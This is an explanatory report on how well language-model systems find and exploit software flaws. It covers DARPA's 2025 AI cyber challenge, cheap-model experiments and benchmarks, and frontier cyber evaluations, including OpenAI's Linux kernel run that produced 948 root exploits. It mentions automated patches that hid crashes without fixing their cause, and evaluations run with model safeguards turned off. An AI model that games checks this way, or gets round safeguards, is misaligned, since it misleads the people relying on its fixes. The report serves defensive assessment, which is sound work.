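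Trail of Bits broke the job into small, fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. Its system, Buttercup, ran standard fuzzers for C and Java, and models wrote extra test inputs for them. Separate agents then diagnosed each flaw, wrote the patch and reviewed failed attempts. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought mid-priced ones would be good enough if each step was small. It used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 the most, and spent nearly all of its model budget with Anthropic.

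Theori, a security company with staff in the US and South Korea, used language models to direct its system. A static analyser called Infer flagged thousands of possible flaws, and AI agents decided which were real and tried to write an input that triggered each one. A fuzzer then used their failed attempts as starting points. Theori's main models were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

Theori's system also submitted patches for flaws it had not proved, up to two for each patch backed by a proof. Only 32% of its counted patches were correct, compared with 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits. Without the resulting 16.3-point penalty, Theori would have finished second. It still spent the least per point of any team, $151, compared with $181 for Trail of Bits and $263 for Team Atlanta.

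### What decided the scores

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability and accuracy mattered most. Team Atlanta had a clear lead early on, but it gained most of its winning margin after its rivals' systems had stopped working. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Buttercup shows no activity after the third, and Theori's system shows none after the fourth. 42-b3yond-6ug, a team based at Northwestern University, proved almost as many flaws as the winner, but a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches left it in sixth place.

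The same thing nearly happened to the winner. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* describes how the team had programmed Atlantis not to edit test files, which it recognised by the letters "fuzz" in their path. The organisers had put every program in a folder whose name began with "ossfuzz", so Atlantis produced no patches in its final test. The team found the mistake hours before the deadline.

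To see how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer with no language model. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The test favoured the fuzzer, which started from the parts of each program where a flaw was known to be reachable. The organisers had also made some flaws easy on purpose because they wanted to test patching. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

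The seven systems together found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Neither the systems nor the fuzzer found another seven. Language models were probably responsible for finding most of the 22. Many of these flaws could be triggered only by an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet with particular contents, which random changes almost never produce but a model can work out from the code. The team Fuzzing Brain used only language models and plain fuzzing, and it found several of these flaws.

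Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system received a recent change to the code. Those changes were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while the largest program in the final had 4.9 million lines. This approach suits software makers, who can check each change before releasing it. The results are weaker evidence about finding old flaws in a large body of code, where Anthropic made its strongest claims for Mythos Preview.

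Results for patching were similarly mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general programming agent running on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proof of each of the 63 flaws. It wrote patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected every patch for 20 of these, leaving 33 fixed at a total model cost of about $120. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

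### What the final says about cheaper models

The final can't settle whether defenders need frontier models, because every team could buy the same ones and the organisers didn't require any team to use weaker ones. Teams had little reason to try open-weight models. Two teams trained their own versions, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions add a separate track for open-weight models.

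The results still offer some hints about finding flaws of this kind. 42-b3yond-6ug's system, built mainly on fuzzing, proved 41 flaws with $1,100 of model spending, about 4% of the $29,400 that the winner, Team Atlanta, spent to prove 43. It was relatively weak in Java, where Theori's model-led design had the highest score for proofs. The spending figures are harder to interpret for patching, because the bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's system hides how good its patches were.

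The finalists' systems ran on models that were strong in mid-2025, about a year and a half ago. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months in cyber work, so the best of them should now be well ahead of anything the finalists used. If that holds for the finalists' tasks, a defender could now run these systems on a downloadable model and do at least as well as the finalists. However, this is an inference from other tests, and a scaffold tuned to one model may work worse with another.

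Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, provide more direct evidence. They adapted most of Atlantis's flaw-finding software to run on one machine and tested it on eight open-source projects, some of which others had fuzzed heavily for years. Each run had a $50 budget for a mix of Claude and GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. By publication, maintainers had fixed three of the 10, confirmed one and not yet responded about the other six. A system with a modest budget and a mix that included an older model can therefore still find real flaws, but this result doesn't show how many a frontier model would have found in the same code.

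These results concern a fixed level of skill. They don't address the stronger claim that defenders must stay ahead of attackers at every date, because the 2025 final had no attackers. In 2016 the machines had to defend against each other. In 2025 the closest equivalent was that the organisers tested each patch against rival teams' proofs. No one searched the patched code again later with a better model.

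The organisers also did work that defenders normally have to do themselves. They chose the programs, made sure the code would build, and supplied fuzzing harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs to a particular part of the software. They didn't score five tasks that lacked harnesses. A patch earned points when the organisers accepted it, so the contest didn't test installing patches.

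### What became of the systems

All seven finalists released their systems as open-source software, as the rules required, but few outsiders could use them at first. Chin and colleagues, who include builders of Atlantis, examined all seven more than six months after the final and judged them largely unusable outside their original teams. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that DARPA had since closed. Four other teams did provide versions or instructions for running their systems locally, and Trail of Bits says that Buttercup works on a laptop.

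Chin and colleagues built a common framework to solve this problem. It runs any system adapted to it on an ordinary machine and limits how much the system can spend on models. Adapting each part of Atlantis took one to about four days, so the barrier was mostly engineering work that had been neglected. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts the framework and Fuzzing Brain's system.

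The teams have kept finding flaws in real software. DARPA paid them to hunt in important projects until March 2026, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million it had set aside. Woeste gives later totals for individual teams, some of which may overlap with the 83:

- Fuzzing Brain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36.
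- Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, of which maintainers fixed nine and confirmed eight more.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 in other software.

These numbers are small compared with the thousands of zero-days Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. The two efforts differed in money, staff and choice of targets as well as models, so the gap doesn't measure what the better model added.

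The finalists present their tools as the cheaper choice. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and get little useful information. His firm makes a competing tool, which cost $39,600 to run on about two dozen projects in the final.

A low price has not been enough to bring these systems to real customers. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for medical devices because the software on those devices usually comes without readable source code. Theori sells its system commercially, but by May 2026 it had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. According to Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, some operators don't see how the system would fit their equipment, some think their own staff are enough, and others want to use it but can't get permission.

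## Experiments with small and specialised models

Controlled experiments can test small models directly, as DARPA's 2025 final did not. Companies that sell security products have run most of them.

### AISLE's test of the showcased flaws

In April 2026, Fort gave small, cheap models two of the flaws that Anthropic showcased when it announced Mythos Preview. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let a stranger take control of some file servers. The other was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

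For the FreeBSD test, Fort gave eight models only the function that contained the flaw, told them what it did and which value came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. Each had a single attempt with no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

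The OpenBSD flaw is harder to see because it depends on what happens when a counter grows so large that it wraps around. The models were prompted to consider wraparound, but only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning that Anthropic had published. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, recovered part of it and got an A-minus from Fort. The other six got grades from B-plus to F, and one of them called the code "robust".

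Fort also tried a short Java program that seems to put a user's input into a database query but discards it. GPT-OSS-20b correctly called the program safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every version of GPT-4.1 wrongly called it vulnerable. GPT-OSS-120b, which did best on the OpenBSD flaw, also got the Java program wrong. Fort concludes that skill at security work is "jagged", meaning that it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price. One snippet is weak evidence for that, especially since Fort thinks large models almost certainly saw it in training.

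A critic, Chase Brower, suggested a better test of false alarms. Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on the corrected code, and 12 of the 18 runs produced a false alarm. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in every run, whether or not the code contained one, so their success on the original function doesn't show that they can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

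### From one function to a whole kernel

The main objection to AISLE's test, which Fort concedes, is that the models did not have to search for the flaw. Many people who cited the test left this out. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), traces how the claim became stronger as people repeated it. It adds that Bruce Schneier, who relied on AISLE's test when he called Mythos marketing hype, apparently advises AISLE.

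Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked five models, including three of the leading public models at the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), to find the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in the single function. Each model had eight attempts at each task. None of the 80 whole-file attempts gave a fully correct answer. With the single function, all three leading models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time, but at most four of the five models' 40 attempts identified every part of the OpenBSD flaw.

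So narrowing the search matters a great deal. The large models also failed on whole files, so the test doesn't show that small models are the problem. It also doesn't show that Mythos would have succeeded in eight attempts, because Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs.

Fort, in *System Over Model*, replied with a deliberately simple scanner called nano-analyzer. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. In a second request, a model looks for flaws. In further requests, it tries to disprove each reported flaw and can search the rest of the code for evidence. A last request produces the final decision.

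Fort first ran the scanner on the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs. It did not report the flaw in any of three runs on the corrected file, where it had previously raised a false alarm every time. In a rough comparison with Semgrep's test, GPT-5.4 came close in two of eight attempts with Semgrep's plain request and succeeded in all three with Fort's scanner. Some of that improvement probably comes from Fort's prompts, which focus on memory-safety flaws like this one. Fort also counted only false alarms about this flaw, so the scanner may have raised others in the same file.

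The harder test was the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's cheapest model, scanned it in ten hours, and hundreds of reports passed the scanner's own checks. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner had ranked highest, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating another, a memory-safety error about 26 years old. The models cost less than $100 to run for the whole weekend's work, which included a scan of OpenBSD's kernel.

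This is good evidence against the claim that cheap models can do nothing without hints, but weaker evidence that they can replace Mythos. Fort expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system found, and doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. Nobody checked the hundreds of lower-ranked reports, so a serious flaw could be among them. The team used coding assistants to examine the top reports, and Fort doesn't name the models behind them, so a much stronger model may have done the hardest part of the sorting.

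Other replications are hard to compare. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes progress on flaws in FreeBSD, OpenBSD, FFmpeg and other software, but public models are not necessarily small. Fort later counted three FreeBSD CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, but that tally covers AISLE's full commercial system, which can use any model.

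### HoF-Bench

In July 2026 AISLE published a larger and more careful test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026). It checked whether cheaper models could rediscover 95 CVEs that AISLE's system had found in eight open-source projects. Four of the projects are written in C: OpenSSL, curl, the encryption library GnuTLS and the Apache web server. The other four are web applications written in PHP or JavaScript.

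The ten models were five open-weight models and five small models from OpenAI and Google, priced at $0.03 to $1.50 per million input tokens. All ran in the same scaffold, which resembles nano-analyzer. Each model made four passes over every flaw with the briefing stage and four without it, for a total of 7,600 runs. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then judged the reports without being shown which model had written them. A report counted only if it identified the same code, cause, conditions for attack and harm as the original CVE.

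OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did best, finding 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62, and the weakest of the ten, Mistral Small 4, found 38. Together, the ten models found 84 with the briefing, or 85 counting runs without it.

#### Why repeated passes help

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can report a flaw on one run and miss it on the next. If a model has a chance p of finding a flaw on each run, and the runs are independent, then:

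chance of finding it at least once in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of finding a flaw in each run, four runs will find it 76% of the time. In HoF-Bench, going from one run to four added about 12 to 20 flaws per model. Of the flaws a model found, 62% turned up in only some of its four runs. A company that scans its code once and gets a clean result may therefore still have flaws that more scans would find.

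But repeated passes by the same model are not fully independent. Simecek and colleagues found that they agree more than the formula assumes, so a model that misses a flaw once tends to miss it again. Switching models helps because different models miss partly different flaws. One pass from each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes of Luna alone. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while Luna's four passes cost $128.

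An earlier AISLE workshop paper, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, found a bigger difference. Reaching an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of 50 flaws cost $41 with repeated runs of the strongest model and under $1 with a mix of cheap ones. However, the researchers had deliberately picked flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, and repeated runs and a mix of models help most with such flaws.

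Other additions to the scaffold did much less. The briefing raised total successes across all ten models from 493 to 514, out of a possible 950, but also increased the number of separate reports from 1,664 to 2,088. Three rounds of checking plus a final decision kept only slightly more of the real finds than a single round did, and accounted for most of the cost.

#### Which flaws the models missed

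The programming language made more difference than the type of flaw. The table gives results after four passes with the briefing.

| Language | Flaws | Typical (median) model found | Best model found | No model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The pattern also holds within a single type of flaw. For mistakes in checking who a user is or what they may do, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw, but only 3.0 found each C flaw. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in web applications the evidence is usually in the file itself, while in C it often depends on calls from elsewhere in the program.

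These results bear on whether cheap tools can find every flaw if they run often enough. Ten models made 40 passes with the briefing and still missed a fifth of the C flaws, which were in software that much of the internet depends on. More passes might find a few more, but the later ones added little. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* concedes that many discoveries "still resist serious effort, even from frontier AI".

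#### What HoF-Bench leaves out

The models' biggest help was a list of one to seven files to examine for each flaw, always including the vulnerable one. These files typically totalled about 900 lines. The test therefore skips the search through a whole codebase, and that search was what the dispute over AISLE's first experiment was about.

HoF-Bench also measures only recall, the share of known flaws that a model finds. Every task contained a known flaw, and nobody checked whether the models' additional reports were false alarms or other real flaws. The CVEs were public, so some models may have been trained on them.

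The choice of flaws also favours AISLE's approach. AISLE's own system had already found every one, so the test could not include a flaw that only Mythos could find. That system may itself have used strong models to find them. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call their work a "vendor-constructed benchmark".

The test included no frontier model, which is the main gap in its evidence on whether defenders need one. The case for cheap models would be very strong if a frontier model had found 66 of the 95 flaws, but would look much weaker if it had found them all.

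Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compared cheap and expensive models on one kind of flaw, where a web application lets one user open another user's records. The models searched four codebases for these flaws, 144 of which human reviewers had confirmed. In the table, precision is the share of a model's reports that were correct.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
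|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | $3.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |

Luna came close to Opus 5 for about a seventh of the price, which supports AISLE's view. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, which nearly tied with Luna on HoF-Bench, found only about a fifth as many flaws here. The two tests used different flaws and numbers of passes, so they aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that giving models the right files hides large differences in how well they search.

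Mythos found only 13.9% of the flaws, but this is weak evidence of the model's ability. Semgrep could run it only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored its reports by a different method. The choice of scaffold generally affected results greatly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst. Semgrep sells one of the scaffolds it tested.

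### Models trained for security work

General-purpose small models did all the work in AISLE's experiments. Some companies instead take a small model and train it further on security tasks.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon et al., 2025) describes IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, which have 4 to 20 billion parameters. Their best-known result is on identifying the type of programming weakness behind a known vulnerability from its description. The largest CyberPal model got 87.4% right, compared with 69.0% for the general model IBM started from. It also beat OpenAI's o1 and Google's Sec-Gemini v1, both far behind today's frontier. Training added less than three percentage points to the largest CyberPal model's score on matching reports about attackers to a standard list of their techniques.

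IBM employed all the CyberPal researchers. Outsiders wrote the classification test, but at least four of the nine main tests came from earlier work by members of the same team. AISLE is generous in describing the classification task as the one "that matters most for defenders". Labelling known vulnerabilities helps a company sort its backlog, but somebody has to find the flaws first, and CyberPal's headline tests don't cover that.

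Cisco's Antares models look for flaws in code. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained versions with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and tested them on VLoc Bench, a set of 500 tasks drawn from 290 real code repositories. In each task, the model is given only the type of weakness to look for. It can then run up to 15 commands to search and read the code before listing the files it identifies as vulnerable.

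On average, 30% of the files the largest Antares model named were vulnerable, and it found 22% of all the vulnerable files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, scored 31% and 22%. Running all 500 tasks cost less than $1 with Antares and $141 with GPT-5.5 at its default setting. Semgrep and CodeQL, two widely used scanners that have no language model, scored far lower than either.

Part of this success comes from training, because Cisco trained Antares with the same commands and the same kind of scoring that the test uses. GPT-5.5 had no such preparation. Cisco kept the training and test repositories separate. The comparison included no Anthropic model.

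Antares was at its best in very small repositories, but GPT-5.5 outscored it in those larger than 10 megabytes, which made up nearly half of the tasks. Antares scored close to zero on the hardest quarter of tasks. Every task contained a flaw, and Cisco did not run the part of the test that uses corrected code, so these results don't show how often Antares would raise a false alarm on safe software. Cisco has not publicly released the 3-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download, scored slightly lower overall.

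The boldest claims for specialised models come from the company SuperIntel. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared six general models with two of SuperIntel's own, both built on an open model with 80 billion parameters. In one half of the study, the models judged 150 separate functions from a test set made by outside researchers. SuperIntel's defence model found 66 of the 78 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged seven of the 72 safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 72 but wrongly flagged 31. SuperIntel trained its model to call code safe when in doubt, so it missed six more flaws than Claude but raised 24 fewer false alarms. Many companies would accept that trade-off, though perhaps not for critical software such as a power station's control system.

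In the other half, AI agents probed five running web applications that SuperIntel had built with 118 flaws in them. Anthropic's Claude Code found 17 when simply told to look for flaws, 36 when it also had standard security tools, and 83 with detailed procedures for each type of flaw. (The paper's text gives lower percentages for general models than the first two counts imply.) A more tightly automated system found 68, and replacing Claude with SuperIntel's own models in that system made little difference. Dahiya and colleagues present the study as a case for specialised models, but this half is evidence for good procedures instead. SuperIntel also generated some of its training data from benchmark targets, so its models may have been trained on material close to the test.

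*The Semantic Trap* (2026) raises the more basic worry that a specialised model trained on examples of vulnerable code may learn which kinds of code tend to have flaws, such as code that manages memory, without learning what makes a particular piece unsafe. Such a model could score well on a test and still flag the same code after someone had fixed it. Corrected versions of vulnerable code are a good check because the fix removes the flaw without changing the code's purpose.

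### Which jobs small models can do, and how much checking they leave

Many of these tests make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice, because about half of the code they use, or all of it, is vulnerable. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain flaws. If SuperIntel's defence model performed as it did in the test, it would find eight or nine of the flaws and wrongly flag about 970 safe functions. A reviewer would have to read more than 100 reports for each real flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would wrongly flag about 4,300 safe functions. Either model would need a scaffold to filter the reports before a company could use it this way.

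Academic tests on whole projects have had similar results. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that tools built on language models and traditional tools both had very high rates of false reports. Some of the language-model tools took days to run and used hundreds of millions of tokens.

Better scaffolds reduce the burden considerably. On HoF-Bench, the models produced 3.4 separate reports per rediscovered CVE without the briefing and 4.1 with it. Some of the extra reports may describe real flaws, but the ratio comes from files that AISLE already knew were vulnerable. Scanning a whole codebase would add reports from the other files.

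The earlier cost example assumed that checking each report costs $150. At that rate, checking four reports costs $600, while running the models cost $1 or $2 per flaw found. Using three cheap models instead of Luna saves $62, which is less than the cost of checking one report.

Mythos appears to do much better on this count. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of its candidate flaws in open-source software and judged 90.8% of them real. The firms had not reviewed another 21,119, but if the reviewed candidates were typical, Mythos produces about 1.1 reports per real flaw. The figure describes Mythos together with Anthropic's own checking process, and nobody has published results for a cheap model put through the same process.

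The evidence is strongest for using small models to label known vulnerabilities and to read code one file at a time, several times over, with a scaffold that filters their reports. Used that way, they find most of the known flaws in web applications and perhaps a third of those in C. Companies can afford to run them on every change to their code. The evidence is much weaker for using them to search large repositories or find subtle flaws in C. None of these experiments tested small models on writing patches, and none measured how many hours people spent checking the reports.

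## How far models behind the frontier trail it in cyber tests

The experiments with small models mostly tested whether they could find flaws. Government institutes and AI companies have also tested whether models can exploit flaws, and there the strongest models have a bigger lead. They use four kinds of test:

- In a hacking exercise, the model has to break into a small system built for the purpose, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
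- In a simulated network, the model starts with access to one part and has to work its way through the other machines, as an intruder in a company would.
- In an exploit-building test, the testers point out a known flaw and the model has to write an attack that uses it.
- In an open search, the model looks for new flaws in a large body of real code.

An open search is closest to what defenders do, but it is hard to score because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains.

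### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones on 70 hacking exercises in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The easiest exercises suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require more than ten years of experience in the field. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

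Frontier models had already improved by then. Mythos Preview, announced in April, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, according to Mosk. A year earlier, no model could solve them.

AISI's best-known simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was itself behind the frontier.

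AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. This matters to anyone building a system around a cheaper model, because a good scaffold can help the model keep track but probably can't supply a missing skill.

Cheaper models save a lot of money when they succeed. On exercises that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per exercise, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

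These networks had no security staff or monitoring tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results probably overstate how far any of the models would get in a company that monitors its systems. They also don't show how monitoring would change the gap between models. Weaker models might fall further behind if avoiding detection takes extra skill.

### Building an exploit for a known flaw

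ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from causing a crash to running code of its choice. A model that earns half of the possible achievements scores 50%, even if it completes exploits for fewer than half of the flaws.

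The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran this test and a set of hard hacking exercises. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Hacking exercises | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |

GLM-5.2 reached 60% of Mythos Preview's score on the exercises but only 37% of its score on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the exercises but was far behind it at building exploits. This fits Fort's argument that a model's rank on one security task is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

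CAISI turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions restrict risky cyber work, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. For a user without special access, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the one in the table.

These scores date from July, and companies in both countries have released stronger models since. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Later measurements put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, a wider gap than the headline suggests.

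*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model about two months older. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, but when Anthropic asked it to write exploits for them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working exploits.

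A broader test by the same team covered about 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also gained complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 gained control of none. Its lead was again much larger for serious attacks than for simple crashes. Both results come from the company that sells Mythos Preview, which published them the day it announced the model.

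OpenAI's results show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, initially available to about 30 partners. CyberMaterial compares it with an earlier preview on two tests. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws, the score rose from 81.8% to 85.6%. On ExploitGym, an academic test where models try to turn 898 flaws into working exploits, it rose from 25.95% to 39.5%, or from about 233 flaws to about 355. The CyberGym gain was smaller partly because a model that already scores above 80% has little room to improve.

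### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In October 2026, OpenAI ran a very large experiment in which an unreleased security model both searched for flaws and built exploits. Its target was the kernel of Linux, the operating system of many of the world's servers. OpenAI published the results on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. News reports disagree about which model it used, but Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber.

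As Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes the process, one group of AI agents picked out promising parts of the code and another looked for flaws in them. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated test machine, build an exploit and draft a patch. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number left after each stage:

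- The agents reported 2,308 possible flaws.
- They reproduced 1,724 of them.
- They built 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.
- After removing variants of the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws behind those exploits.

An attacker can use these 948 flaws only after gaining some access to the machine. The flaws then make a small break-in much worse, for instance by letting someone who has stolen one employee's password take over a server.

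The run cost $1.21 million in model fees, or $1,279 per exploited flaw, excluding the time of the people who reviewed the results. Hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenNET adds that the agents examined only 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel's code. They chose the most promising parts, so the rest presumably has fewer flaws per line, but the kernel clearly still has many left to find.

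#### How an older model did

OpenAI had carried out a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which found and exploited 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run found 5.7 times as many, even though developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel.

October's budget was also more than twice as large. If the July results had grown in proportion to spending, $1.21 million would have yielded about 390 flaws, still well under half of 948. Improvements to the scaffold between the two runs may explain some of the remaining difference.

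The comparison is the best evidence so far that a better model helps a lot in an open search of a large codebase. None of the small-model experiments measured this well. But the comparison counts only flaws that the model also exploited. GPT-5.6 Sol may have found many more that it couldn't exploit, in which case the gap in finding flaws is smaller than the gap in the totals.

#### How much hardening helped

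OpenAI's main tests used a standard version of Linux with its usual protections turned on. The company also tried exploits on a more locked-down system that Google uses for a hacking contest. OpenNET reports that 21 of them gained full control there, about 2% as many as on the standard system. Exploits tailored to the locked-down system might do better, and 21 is still a lot, given that all the contest's entrants together made 26 successful attacks of this kind in 2026. Even so, switching off parts of the kernel that a server doesn't need, which doesn't require an AI model, appears to block most of these attacks.

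#### Known flaws and the maintainers' response

OpenAI drafted patches that people then had to review and the kernel's maintainers had to accept, although some headlines said it had already patched nearly 1,000 flaws. When the ten days of running and analysis ended, the kernel already contained fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, developers were preparing patches for another 43, and people were discussing a further 299 in public. At least 545 had not reached any of these stages.

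Radar Digital notes that these numbers partly reflect kernel developers' independent work, so other people were finding some of the same flaws at about the same time, perhaps with their own AI. If even half of the 299 were found independently, the overlap would be around 16%, well above the 5.7% a year in RAND's study. That higher overlap would favour defenders.

OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly, but they already had a heavy workload before its reports arrived. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. In September, Tom's Hardware quoted maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" in the headline of *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. OpenAI can reduce their work by supplying tested patches, though somebody still has to check that each one doesn't break anything.

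### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Researchers often measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They give both kinds of model the same tests, find the first closed model that did as well as the open-weight one, and count the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed like Opus 4.6, released in February, so it lagged by four months.

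When models have taken different sets of tests, researchers first have to put them on one scale. CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding (odds of 1 to 1), while a model 400 points weaker has a 9% chance (odds of 1 to 10).

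A third approach compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on hacking tasks of a little over three hours, and that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months. The open-weight GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind, so it could handle tasks about half as long.

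| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking exercises | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking exercises | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber tests combined | About 4 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of task | 5.7 months |
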